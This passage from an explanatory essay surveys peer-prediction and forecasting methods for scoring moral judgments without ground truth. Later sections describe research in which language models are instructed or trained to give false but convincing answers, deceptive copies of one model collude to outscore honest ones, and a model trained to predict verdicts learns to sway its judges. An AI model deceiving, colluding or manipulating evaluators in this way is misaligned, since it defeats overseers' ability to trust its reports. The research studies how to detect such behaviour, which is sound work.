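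Given the error rates, honesty is the best strategy whatever the peers do, provided each peer behaves the same way on every question. In Liu and Chen's tests on seven sets of human judgments, their scores ranked people much as ordinary scores computed from the true answers did. On data from a forecasting competition, their scores came close to the participants' real Brier scores. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) observes that these experiments were meant to support a guarantee about average scores, and that Liu and Chen did not treat the accuracy of the scores people actually receive as a goal in its own right. An organiser needs those individual scores to be accurate to decide which of two speakers to trust.

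Researchers running prediction markets on whether scientific findings would replicate also tried the technique on questions that would never resolve. *Replication Markets* (2020) says the remaining difficulty is finding a substitute for the truth with known error rates, and acknowledges that without the truth it is hard to tell whether the method picked the best experts.

The judges in the moral case also have to be independent once the truth is fixed, as they did in the octopus sums once the state was fixed. If they share a religion or a newspaper, the three frequencies reflect that background instead of the truth. The organiser would still find two groups of acts and get a correction formula, but "true" would be only his label for one of the groups.

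### Scoring written answers

A judge who writes a paragraph about octopuses reveals more than one who ticks a box, but two paragraphs almost never match. They can still be compared using a language model, which can estimate how probable a text is. The organiser uses the model to estimate the probability of Ben's paragraph given only the question, and then given both the question and Ann's paragraph. Ann's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first.

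Suppose Ben objects that octopuses die slowly after fishermen land them, and the model gives this objection a 2% chance without Ann's answer. If Ann described how octopuses die, the chance might rise to 10%, and her score is ln(0.10 / 0.02) = 1.61. If she wrote only that eating octopus is cruel, it might rise to 2.2%, and she scores 0.10. Averaged over many pairs of judges, this score is again the mutual information between their answers, as long as the model's probabilities are right. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) applies peer prediction to written evaluations in a similar way.

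The organiser can also reduce each text to a list of features and score those. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to turn each written review into 19 numbers, then applies a version of correlated agreement. Choosing the features lets the organiser exclude irrelevant similarities, but it also excludes any argument he didn't anticipate. If he scores the raw text instead, any similarity can affect the score. Two judges who both write long, indignant paragraphs, or who both use the vocabulary of the same political party, make each other's words more predictable even if neither has thought about octopuses.

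### Agreeing through a shortcut

Yes-or-no answers have the same problem. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that the guarantees for multi-question methods assume each judge has only one signal per question. A student grading an essay can also notice its length, formatting or number of grammatical mistakes without effort, and other students will notice the same things.

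If the octopus judges agree to say "wrong" whenever the question has an even number of words, they always match on a shared question and match half the time on unrelated questions. Each earns the difference, 0.5, which is 16 times what honest judges earn. Subtracting the usual agreement stops people from giving the same answer to everything, but it doesn't stop this strategy, because these judges' answers vary from question to question.

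They prove that this is unavoidable for any method that uses only the reports and does not assume knowledge of how the careful signal is distributed. Such a method can base payments only on the pattern in the reports. If a low-effort signal produces the same pattern as careful thought, judges who use it earn the same money for less work, so there will always be situations where everyone prefers the shortcut.

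Shnayder and colleagues accept the point and add that honesty is safe when judges would earn more from the careful signal than from any shortcut. The octopus panel falls far short of that condition. If a cue divides the questions evenly, two judges who use it will outscore honest reflection as long as they read it the same way more than 53.1% of the time. Judges would very probably agree that often on whether a claim sounds like something an animal-rights campaigner would say.

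Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that including trusted judges, however few, removes the equilibria in which nobody makes an effort. The result fails if judges can take a shortcut such as counting words. When everyone else except the trusted judges counts words, an honest judge scores 0.031 if her peer is a trusted judge and zero otherwise, so honesty scores higher than counting words only if the peer is a trusted judge at least 94% of the time.

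Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, in a paper subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", prefer to use the trusted judges alone. The organiser checks an answer against a trusted report with some small probability and otherwise pays a flat sum, so nobody gains by coordinating. They prove that this makes honesty a dominant strategy. They also prove that, for the methods they examined, it needs no more checks than a combination of checks and peer prediction would need to make honesty the most profitable equilibrium, because the combination has to outweigh the reward for coordinating. Teaching assistants can supply the trusted reports in a university course, but moral questions have no obvious equivalent.

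### Discounting what a model would say

A newer shortcut is to paste the question into a chatbot. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues have the organiser collect a model's answers too, group the questions by those answers, and apply correlated agreement within each group. Suppose the model's answer is "wrong" for both octopus and bees. Two judges who copied it gain a point because their octopus answers match, but lose it because one's octopus answer also matches the other's answer about bees.

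For this to work against every kind of cheating, the organiser's sample must account for all the agreement that the shortcut creates. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does, using five language models and two collections of human judgments. One contained 3,459 social media comments that people had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic, which is about as close as these tests come to moral questions. The other contained 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers. This condition generally failed, because even independent answers from the same model stayed correlated after the adjustment.

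A weaker condition did hold when the organiser and the cheaters used the same model: people agreed with each other more than they agreed with the model, and more than the model's answers agreed with each other. That is enough to protect against judges who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest, but not against someone who thinks about each question and then blends her view with the model's.

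They then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters, including some who copied GPT-4. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen real worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Judgment | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement, adjusted for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
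| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The adjustment made little difference to the first three judgments and a large one to the last. It helped most when the mix of cheaters was unfavourable. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds that judged chatbot answers, the unadjusted score reached at most 0.43, while the adjusted score reached up to 0.77. The five models were small or old by today's standards. Zhang and colleagues found that no model reproduces the way people agree, but they claim this only for the time of the study.

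With better models, the adjustment would lower honest judges' scores too. Suppose a model could tell which acts 80% of careful people condemn and which only 55% do. Within each group of acts, honest judges would agree no more often on a shared question than on unrelated ones, so they would all earn zero, like the people who copied. The adjustment rewards judges only for agreement beyond what the model's answer explains, and on a moral question the model may already have learned most of what careful people have in common.

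The same method could work against other shortcuts. An organiser worried about political cues could have a model label each claim as left-wing or right-wing and compare answers only within each group. But the organiser has to think of the cue first, and each new label leaves fewer questions in each group.

### Whether moral questions can share a pool

All the methods in this section that compare answers across questions assume that the questions look alike to people who haven't yet thought about them. A stack of essays on the same topic nearly meets this assumption, but a list of questions about octopuses, euthanasia and tax evasion doesn't, because people already know roughly how opinion divides on each.

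Suppose half the list consists of acts like eating octopus, and the other half of acts that most people accept, such as keeping a cat indoors, which either 20% or 45% condemn. Everyone knows which kind each act is. Honest judges match on 59.3% of shared questions and 50% of unrelated ones, so they earn the difference, 0.093. A judge who gives the popular answer to each question matches an honest peer on 67.5% of shared questions and earns 0.175. Honesty is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the organiser has the same problem as under output agreement.

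He could compare the octopus question only with questions on which the judges expect the same division of opinion. One way to get such questions is to vary a single case, asking about squid, crab, eel and so on. But a judge who believes that eating any animal is wrong will honestly answer "wrong" to every question on that list. She scores exactly zero, as would someone who never read the questions, so the method cannot distinguish a firm principle from a lack of effort.

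The judges may also be too different from one another. Correlated agreement allows them to differ, but only if the pattern of pluses and minuses is the same for every pair. For questions about octopus, that seems plausible. On abortion, a claim that one judge finds obviously right may be one that her peer is especially likely to find wrong, and then two honest, careful judges lose money by being paired.

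## Predicting the later verdicts of other judges

An organiser who cannot find out whether eating octopus is wrong can still find out what other people will say about it after more thought. He could ask a panel to spend a week on the question, or run a survey in ten years, and use the later verdict as the outcome in an ordinary proper scoring rule. The speaker states the probability of a given verdict, as she would for rain, and the organiser doesn't need a long list of similar questions.

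He doesn't need a verdict on every claim either. If the stakes are high enough, convening the panel for a few claims chosen at random afterwards is sufficient, as with spot checks on factual questions.

### When a forecast of a verdict is also a moral confidence

As with any substitute for an outcome, the speaker's best report is the probability that the later judge will say "wrong". Suppose she thinks the judge will say so with probability a if the claim is true and with probability b if it is false. If her moral confidence is q, her best report is

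s = qa + (1 − q)b

This equals q at every level of confidence only if a is 1 and b is 0, which means that she regards the judge as infallible. The table gives her best report for three kinds of judge. The last is a judge from the octopus panel, assuming that eating octopus is wrong in state H and not wrong in state L.

| Moral confidence | Infallible judge | Judge who is right 90% of the time | Judge with a = 0.80, b = 0.55 |
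|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 68% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 79% |

An organiser who knew a and b could recover q from s, much as Liu and Chen correct for a peer's error rates. But a and b are the speaker's own estimates of how the judge will rule, and these will vary between speakers. A speaker who is 95% sure that eating octopus is wrong and expects a judge like those on the panel reports 79%, and so does one who is 79% sure and thinks the judge never makes mistakes.

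The organiser could instead ask the judge for a probability and score the speaker on the squared distance between her report and that probability. Her best report is then the average of the probabilities she thinks the judge might give. Srinivasan and colleagues rely on the known result that this average should equal the speaker's own probability if the judge has all her information and more, and both started from the same prior. Suppose she is 70% confident, and the judge will also have read a new study of pain in octopuses. She thinks the study is equally likely to move a reasonable person up to 90% or down to 50%, so the average is still 70%. If she were sure it would move people to 90%, she would already have a reason to be at 90% herself.

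This condition is less demanding than infallibility, but moral disagreements often violate it. A vegan and a squid fisherman can read the same study and still disagree widely because they started with different beliefs. The judge also has to state her real opinion. Nobody is scoring her, but a flat fee at least gives her no reason to lie.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues devised reciprocal scoring for factual questions that nobody can resolve in time. The organiser divides forecasters into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and her prize gets smaller as the squared distance between her prediction and that median grows.

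Karger and colleagues tested the idea on questions that did resolve, so that they could check the answers. In June 2021, 1,479 people on Prolific (1,284 after exclusions) forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the price of oil, new COVID cases in India and the temperature in Sydney. Each participant gave a central estimate for each quantity and four other percentiles to show their uncertainty. The researchers told a control group that five random people would win $100. In the Brier group, the $100 prizes were for the forecasts closest to the real outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they were for the forecasts closest to those of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments.

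The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts pull its average up.

| Group | People | Central estimates | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
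| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central estimates, the reciprocal group, which predicted the superforecasters, did as well as the Brier group, which predicted reality (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control group. On the full set of percentiles, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03). Both scored groups spent around 42 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 for the control group.

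This is good evidence that people will work hard to predict a panel they believe to be accurate. But the panel was accurate for reasons that a moral panel can't reproduce. Its members were chosen for being right about questions that resolved, and they competed for a prize based on real outcomes. (The reciprocal group was told that the superforecasters' scores depended on matching each other, but the study did not reward them that way.) To repeat the experiment for the octopus claim, the organiser would need judges with a record of correct moral verdicts and some way to reward them for being right again.

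A second study came closer to the moral case because each team predicted the other's estimates and no outcome would settle the questions. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 hypothetical policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Both thought that combining masks with a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives.

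Agreement like this could mean that both teams were close to the truth or that they had read the same papers. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the study, makes this point about the forecasters' agreement with published research, since someone asked to judge these policies would soon find the leading paper and repeat its results. The teams also forecast total deaths without any new policy, and that forecast could be checked. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, and they gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The real figure had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. This shows that two careful panels can agree and both be far off, though it doesn't show that their ranking of the policies was wrong. If two moral panels agreed, there would be no outcome like the death count to check their verdicts against.

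Karger has since proposed using such scores beyond factual forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) suggest testing how well forecasters predict each other's judgments of which questions are worth asking and which explanations are insightful. These are value judgments, and an organiser can measure forecasters' skill at predicting them.

Another variant that Karger and colleagues describe could suit moral questions better. Scoblic and others identified four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict each school's forecasts. An organiser could ask a speaker how panels of utilitarians, Catholic theologians and fishermen would each judge the eating of octopus. Her answers would show whether she understood the arguments, but she would still have to decide how much weight each panel deserved,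 and the method would not score that decision.

### Markets that settle on their own last report

A prediction market normally pays out when an event happens. In a self-resolving market, the payout depends on something inside the market, such as its final price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that such a market could work because the question is the one thing all the traders can see, so they would settle into a convention of taking it at face value and betting as if a real outcome would decide it. In their laboratory experiment, traders behaved much as they did in an ordinary market. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in a second paper with the same title, found that matched pairs of ordinary and self-resolving markets moved together more than randomly paired markets did, and that the two kinds were about equally accurate.

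Both experiments needed an ordinary market for comparison, so they used questions with real outcomes. Traders who take such a question at face value look for the answer. It is less clear what taking "Is eating octopus wrong?" at face value would mean. Some traders might bet on their own moral opinion, and others on what they expect most traders to think. No ordinary market exists to show which convention people would adopt.

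Final prices are also easy to manipulate, because anyone who moves the price at the end changes what everyone earns. Srinivasan and colleagues propose a design that makes this harder.

1. Judges arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports, and each states a probability.
2. After every report, the market stops with some small, fixed probability.
3. The last report, r, takes the place of the outcome. A judge who moved the probability from p to q earns r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − q) / (1 − p)].
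4. The final few judges receive a flat fee instead, because they are too close to the end.

Suppose the market estimates the probability that the octopus panel is in state H, where 80% of careful judges condemn eating octopus. It opens at 50%, and Ann, who finds it wrong, reports honestly and moves it to 59.3%. If the last report is 99%, she earns 0.167, and if it is 1%, she loses 0.202. She thinks 99% is the more likely of the two, so she expects to earn about 0.017. If she pretended not to find it wrong and moved the probability to 30.8%, she would expect to lose about 0.155.

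That calculation assumes that Ann's report has no effect on the last one, but later judges see it and learn from it. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example. A judge believes the probability is 49%, but a different signal would have led her to 99%. The only judge after her has almost no information of his own. If she reports 49%, she scores about −0.69. If she reports 99%, he believes her and also says about 99%, and her score improves to −0.055. Hiding her report from the last judge would remove this reason to exaggerate, but she would then shade her answer towards the prior, as under output agreement.

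They solve this by having enough independent judges report after her that her influence fades by the end. By their formula, 78 later judges are enough to guarantee honesty in the octopus example, though fewer might be enough. An organiser who wanted to score about 100 judges would set the chance of stopping after each report to 1 in 178, and each judge would have a 36% chance of getting the flat fee.

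With enough judges, honest reporting is provably an equilibrium, meaning that no judge gains by deviating, given what she has seen and how she expects others to interpret it. Everyone reporting the same number is also an equilibrium, but it pays nothing to anyone after the first judge. This improves on output agreement, where judges earned the full reward for agreeing blindly. The design is still vulnerable if the organiser scores each judge against whoever reports an even number of places later, because judges can then alternate between 0% and 100% and all earn unlimited amounts.

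The proof assumes rational judges who care only about their average payment, know the same prior, and know all this about each other. Different signals must lead to different probabilities, and no signal can be extremely strong or nearly worthless. The signals must also be independent once the true answer is fixed. In the octopus panel, the signals are independent once the state is fixed, so the market finds the state. A judge who is 95% sure that eating octopus is wrong but gives H a probability of 59.3% does best to report 59.3%. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the design on people.

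Manipulation remains possible. If nine of the 178 judges are campaigners who care more about the published number than about the money, there is a 5% chance that one of them makes the last report. They can also mislead the honest judges who come after them, because in equilibrium everyone believes the earlier reports. Campaigners have to outnumber or outlast the honest judges to control the result, so manipulation gets harder as more honest judges take part. The organiser can also average several late reports, as Srinivasan and colleagues recommend, or put trusted judges at the end if he has any.

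Whether honest judges take part depends on what they expect of later judges. If a market had opened in 2020 on whether a social network should remove posts saying that COVID came from a laboratory, a trader could have expected people a few years later to have better evidence. She would have no such expectation about how many angels can dance on the head of a pin, and her best guess would be whatever number she thought others would pick. The question of whether it is wrong to eat octopus falls between these cases. Later judges will probably know more about what octopuses feel, but they may not be better at deciding how much it matters.

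Astral Codex Ten describes a related idea for distant questions, such as whether America will have a higher GDP than China in 2100. Traders today predict the price of a market five years from now, whose traders predict the price of the next, until traders in the last market predict the real answer in 2100. A chain of markets on the octopus question could run just as long, but traders in the last one would have nothing to predict except one another's opinions.

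### Predicting what a person will think after the arguments

AI researchers took up predicting later verdicts because they want models to learn from careful human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict the conclusions that people reach only after extended reasoning, research and discussion. According to Evans's slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the goal was for an AI system to choose the action that people would approve of most after such a process, without making them go through it every time.

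They collected judgments with an app that asked people for rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and for opinions on whether politicians' statements were true. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Evans worked, people gave better answers when they had more time. The researchers then compared several ways of predicting the slow answers, including the kind of algorithm that recommends films from other users' ratings. The project did not lead to much, and in slides about *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* the team joke that it was a clever way to spend a million dollars without getting a conference paper. Ought, a research organisation that worked with them, has a project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, that connects the work to a broader plan in which fast models learn to predict the judgments of people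 who have more and more help.

It made sense to say that slow answers about whales' weights or politicians' statements were better than quick ones, because those answers can be checked. On a moral claim, an organiser could measure whether people's answers change with more time, but not whether they improve.

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes training two models. One predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. The other writes something intended to move the person's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. The person reads it, the first model makes a new prediction, and the process repeats.

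Suppose the first model predicts that the person will end up 80% sure that eating octopus is wrong. The other model then finds an argument about the livelihoods of fishing families that lowers her confidence to 60%. If nothing else the other model could say would change her confidence, the first model should learn to predict 60% from the start. With ideal training, it would predict the confidence she would have after hearing every argument that could change her mind. That is a natural thing to want to know about a moral question, but for a factual question it is only a substitute for the answer.

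A stable number might not exist, though. For any opinion the person holds, the second model may be able to find something that shifts it a little, such as another story about a clever octopus or a hungry village. The usual reply is that a misleading argument stops being worthwhile if another argument would undo its effect, because the first model will predict that her opinion will eventually return. This works only if she hears the other argument before the procedure ends. Her task is also harder than a debate judge's, because she has to reach the conclusion herself rather than just recognise the better of two cases.

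Holmes, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a toy version for a course in 2024 that left out the training steps. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran the full cycle of prediction and argument, also without training anything, and replaced the person with a model. The model gives a probability, and a second copy of it argues for changing that probability. The two copies continue for up to ten rounds, or until the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of each other. Three of the five test sets concern ethics, covering dilemmas from online advice forums, common moral intuitions, and justice. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, between the model's first answer and its last.

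| Model family | Everyday dilemmas | Moral common sense | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +1.19 | +1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen (7 models) | +6.05 | +6.05 | +9.99 |
| Llama (4 models) | +1.14 | +0.66 | −0.86 |

The gains are substantial only for Qwen, and some of its gain might come from having a chance to reconsider, since the comparison is with its first answer. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that all their tests have an answer key and that the same model plays both parts. For the dilemmas, the key is a collection of community judgments. The experiment therefore shows that exchanging arguments can bring some models closer to what people have already said about a case, which is a modest but relevant result for predicting verdicts.

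### When the prediction moves the verdict

A speaker's moral opinion can influence the judge whose verdict she is predicting, whereas a rain forecast can't change the weather. Under the Brier loss, a speaker who reports her best forecast of the verdict still expects to lose s(1 − s), where s is the probability that the judge will say "wrong". If she can influence the judge, she can reduce this loss by making the verdict more predictable. When s is 70%, she expects to lose 0.21. If she persuades the judge so thoroughly that s rises to 90%, she expects to lose only 0.09. Pushing s down to 10% would reduce her expected loss by the same amount, even if she believes that eating octopus is wrong.

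If developers keep whichever version of a model predicts verdicts best, they may end up keeping one that has learned to influence those verdicts, even if nobody intended it.

The simplest defence is to keep the report away from the judge. Karger and colleagues do this by separating the teams and keeping membership anonymous, partly so that friends on opposite sides can't agree on a number in advance. They would also use more than two teams, or score each forecaster against randomly chosen members of the other teams. Where the judge has to see the report, as in Srinivasan and colleagues' market, collecting many independent reports can dilute each one's influence. Market making adds an opponent who is rewarded for undoing the prediction's effect. In a debate, the judge has to hear the speaker's case, so the main protection is again an opponent with the same incentive.

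### Judges who change with the times

Suppose a speaker is 20% confident that eating octopus is wrong but expects a popular documentary to make people squeamish about it. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that a judge in ten years will condemn it, her best report is 70%. Another speaker might be 90% sure that it's wrong but report 40%, because she expects cheap farmed octopus to make people stop thinking about it. Both are predicting public attitudes, so an organiser who read their reports as moral confidence would rank the two speakers in the wrong order.

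The organiser can reduce the problem by shortening the delay. Today's judges, after a week of reading, are less exposed to fashion than strangers in ten years, though they also have less chance to learn anything new. He could average panels from different countries, which would cancel local fashions but not a worldwide one. He could ask each speaker for her own moral confidence as well as her forecast. If she thought the later judges were simply better informed, the two numbers would be the same, by the argument about the study of octopus pain. A gap between them means she expects the judges to change for reasons she doesn't accept. But only the forecast is scored, so the organiser would have to trust her to report her confidence honestly.

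A speaker who expects moral progress would welcome some of this drift. She might be 60% confident today that eating octopus is wrong, be 80% confident that later generations will condemn it, and think they will be right. In that case she should already be more than 60% confident, unless she thinks they will reach that view by luck.

### Expecting others to be conventional

Karger and colleagues describe three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, and saying zero takes the least effort. But if one forecaster always does the serious work, the others know that somebody does, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer, only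 the 500 million equilibrium remains.

Serious work on a moral question may not lead everyone to the same answer. Two people can think hard about octopus for a month and end up disagreeing more. So Bob might be certain that Anna is conscientious and still have no better guess at her verdict than the conventional one. Astral Codex Ten points out that good forecasters who know the panel contains many bad ones will predict bad answers. Karger and colleagues rely on superforecasters partly because everyone involved knows how good they are, but moral judges have no comparable track record.

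Karger and colleagues also offer a formal model in which a forecaster cares about being right and about matching the others. Both aims lead her to report her own signal, and a larger prize makes her work harder to get a precise one. The model assumes that, before looking at the evidence, forecasters consider every possible answer equally likely. On moral questions they usually start with a shared idea of what people think, and this changes the result. Let h be the weight an honest forecaster would put on her own signal, with the rest on the shared starting estimate. Let A be how much she cares about being right and B how much she cares about matching. In equilibrium she puts a weight of

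A × h / [A + B × (1 − h)]

on her own signal. If h is one half and she cares equally about both, the weight falls to one third. If the prize makes matching nine times as important to her, it falls to one eleventh. A bigger prize might still make her think harder, but less of what she thought would reach the organiser.

There is some evidence that even excellent forecasters do this. After the study of COVID policies, 19 of them answered an anonymous survey, and seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. As reasons, seven said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, and four said they had expected the other team to be biased. The seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by only 15% on average, which is small for a death toll. Forecasters would probably be more tempted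 to shift their reports towards the majority view on a moral claim where that view is well known.

### Insight that nobody else has

Suppose a forecaster has read an important article in a language few others know. Under reciprocal scoring, she should ignore it unless she expects the other team to have found it too. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make this unlikely to matter. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

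Moral insight doesn't spread through a team in quite the same way as facts that people can look up. Someone might notice that the case of octopuses shows two beliefs most people hold about animals to be inconsistent. Others couldn't look this up, and many who heard it would resist it at first. Someone who condemned slavery in a society that accepted it would have scored badly against almost any panel of her neighbours, however large. She would have scored better against a panel a century later, but she would have died before she could be rewarded.

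The organiser could let speakers attach their reasons and show them to the judges before the verdict. A good argument would then raise the probability that the judges agree, and its author could honestly report a higher number. Karger and colleagues also suggest having outside judges reward forecasters for the originality and rigour of their reasoning, which would recognise insight separately from the forecast. But showing judges the reasons removes the protection against influence. If judges read the speaker's case against eating octopus and then condemn it, the organiser can't tell from the verdict whether she gave them an insight or talked them into it.

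## Peer scores used to train and evaluate language models

Most of the proofs so far assume judges who care only about their scores, which few people do. A language model can come closer to this assumption because its developers can train it directly on the score. Models also answer long lists of questions cheaply. But a model may learn through training to exploit any flaw in the scoring rule, so a weakness that survey respondents would never notice can matter a great deal.

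### A small model that predicts other models' answers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to models that may know more than the people supervising them. Several models, the participants, answer the same question, and a separate model, the expert, predicts their answers. As with written answers, the more Ann's answer raises the expert's probability of Ben's answer, the higher her score. The organiser repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, then averages Ann's scores.

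The expert predicts one answer from another and does not judge whether either is good. Its prompt describes two students who work separately, then shows three earlier questions with both students' answers, followed by the new question and the first student's answer. The program reads off the probability the expert assigns to the second student's exact words. The method also scores the expert's predictions with a logarithmic rule, in case it has an incentive to misreport them, but Qiu and colleagues did not need this in their experiments.

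The talk that accompanied Qiu, Carroll and Allen's *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* explains the idea with a puzzle about how many full turns a small circle makes when it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The answer is four, because going around the larger circle adds a turn, though three seems obvious. Someone who knows that the answer is four can guess that most people will say three, but someone who says three is unlikely to expect a four. An organiser who can't solve the puzzle can still see which of them better predicts the other's answer.

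Asking participants for predictions directly encourages cheating. If the organiser pays Ann both for predicting Ben and for being hard to predict herself, she can predict him honestly and choose her own answer at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore collect only answers and have the expert make the predictions.

### What the two theorems assume

The first theorem assumes that all the participants and experts share a prior about how the answers are related, though the organiser need not know it. Honest answers and honest probabilities are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score. The proof uses the same fact about mutual information as Kong and Schoenebeck's multi-question methods. As with those methods, everyone would score just as high if all the participants swapped "wrong" and "not wrong" and the experts learned to expect the swap.

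Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic. Their second theorem allows different priors, as long as they are all random draws from the same population. It also assumes that no answer is an overwhelming clue to another participant's answer, and that the probabilities two people give to the same answer differ only by a bounded factor. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning nobody expects to gain more than a small amount ε by misreporting.

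The number of judges and experts needed can be large. Suppose that some judges of the octopus claim expect 80% of their peers to say "wrong" and others expect 40%. Under this score, a judge loses only about 0.011 on average by lying. With ε set to 0.01, which is nearly as large as that loss, the theorem's formula gives about 10,000 judges and 10,000 experts for 95% certainty. (One term in the proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, which would push the number above a million.) The formula gives a sufficient number, so a smaller panel might be enough.

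The experiments don't meet these conditions. The experts are mostly much smaller models than the participants, and they are hard to treat as random draws from the same population or as having the same prior. The theoretical guarantees therefore don't cover these results, which have to be judged as empirical evidence.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues gathered 37,079 questions from existing tests, covering 85 domains including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. Every question had a known answer, which they used only to measure accuracy.

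The participants in the training experiment were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the only expert had 0.135 billion. Qiu and colleagues first damaged the 8-billion-parameter model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer score, to favour the high-scoring kind, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on marks given to each answer by a judge model, the usual alternative, recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

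The same training made little difference to an undamaged Llama model. So the experiment shows that peer scores can undo a particular kind of damage, but it is weaker evidence that they teach a model anything new.

In a second set of tests, Qiu and colleagues prompted some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers, then measured how well the scores separated the two groups. Judge models did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer scores separated the groups better as the expert became smaller relative to the participants, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger.

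Their explanation is that a capable expert can work out most of Ben's answer alone, so Ann's answer hardly matters. A weak expert has to rely on Ann, so a misleading answer from her harms its predictions more. The trend also held when the participants came from different model families, when there were equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and when ordinary training on human feedback had taught the deceptive model to mislead people.

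Smaller experts sometimes work better, but not always. When Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive copy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion expert and on only 44% with a 3-billion one. When the participants had 1.5 billion parameters, the best of the six experts was a 7-billion Qwen model, with which the honest copy scored higher 81% of the time.

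A model instructed to lie is also easier to detect than one making an honest mistake. The table shows how strongly each kind of score correlated with whether an answer was correct.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer score | Judge model's mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
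| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that all these numbers are low partly because each one compares a graded score with a yes-or-no fact. But the signs still matter, and with the two largest experts, correct answers tended to get slightly lower peer scores than incorrect ones. Qiu and colleagues advise trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. An organiser with only moral claims has no such set, and would have to hope that the best expert for factual questions, such as those in physics, was also the best for moral claims, such as those about octopuses.

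How well peer scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average peer score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that the method resists deception better in the sciences because participants' priors differ less there. If so, contested moral claims, on which priors differ widely, are close to the worst case for it.

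### When the deceivers are not a minority

The theorems show that a participant who lies alone is penalised, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover collusion. In tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, one deceptive participant scored worse than the three honest ones, but when two or more were deceptive, deception scored better than honesty. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honesty still scored better when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The deceptive participants had not agreed to collude, but they were copies of one model with the same instructions, which was enough for their answers to help predict each other.

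In the talk, Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse, as blockchains do, but call such remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions". They suggest the same remedy for a second problem, which is that Ann has no reason to mention something only she knows, because it will not help the expert predict Ben. Karger and colleagues faced the same problem with the forecaster who reads an article in a language few others know.

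Diversity may be hard to get among AI systems because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. A moral view common in that text could make them agree even if none of them is deceptive.

### Sixty-four answers from one model

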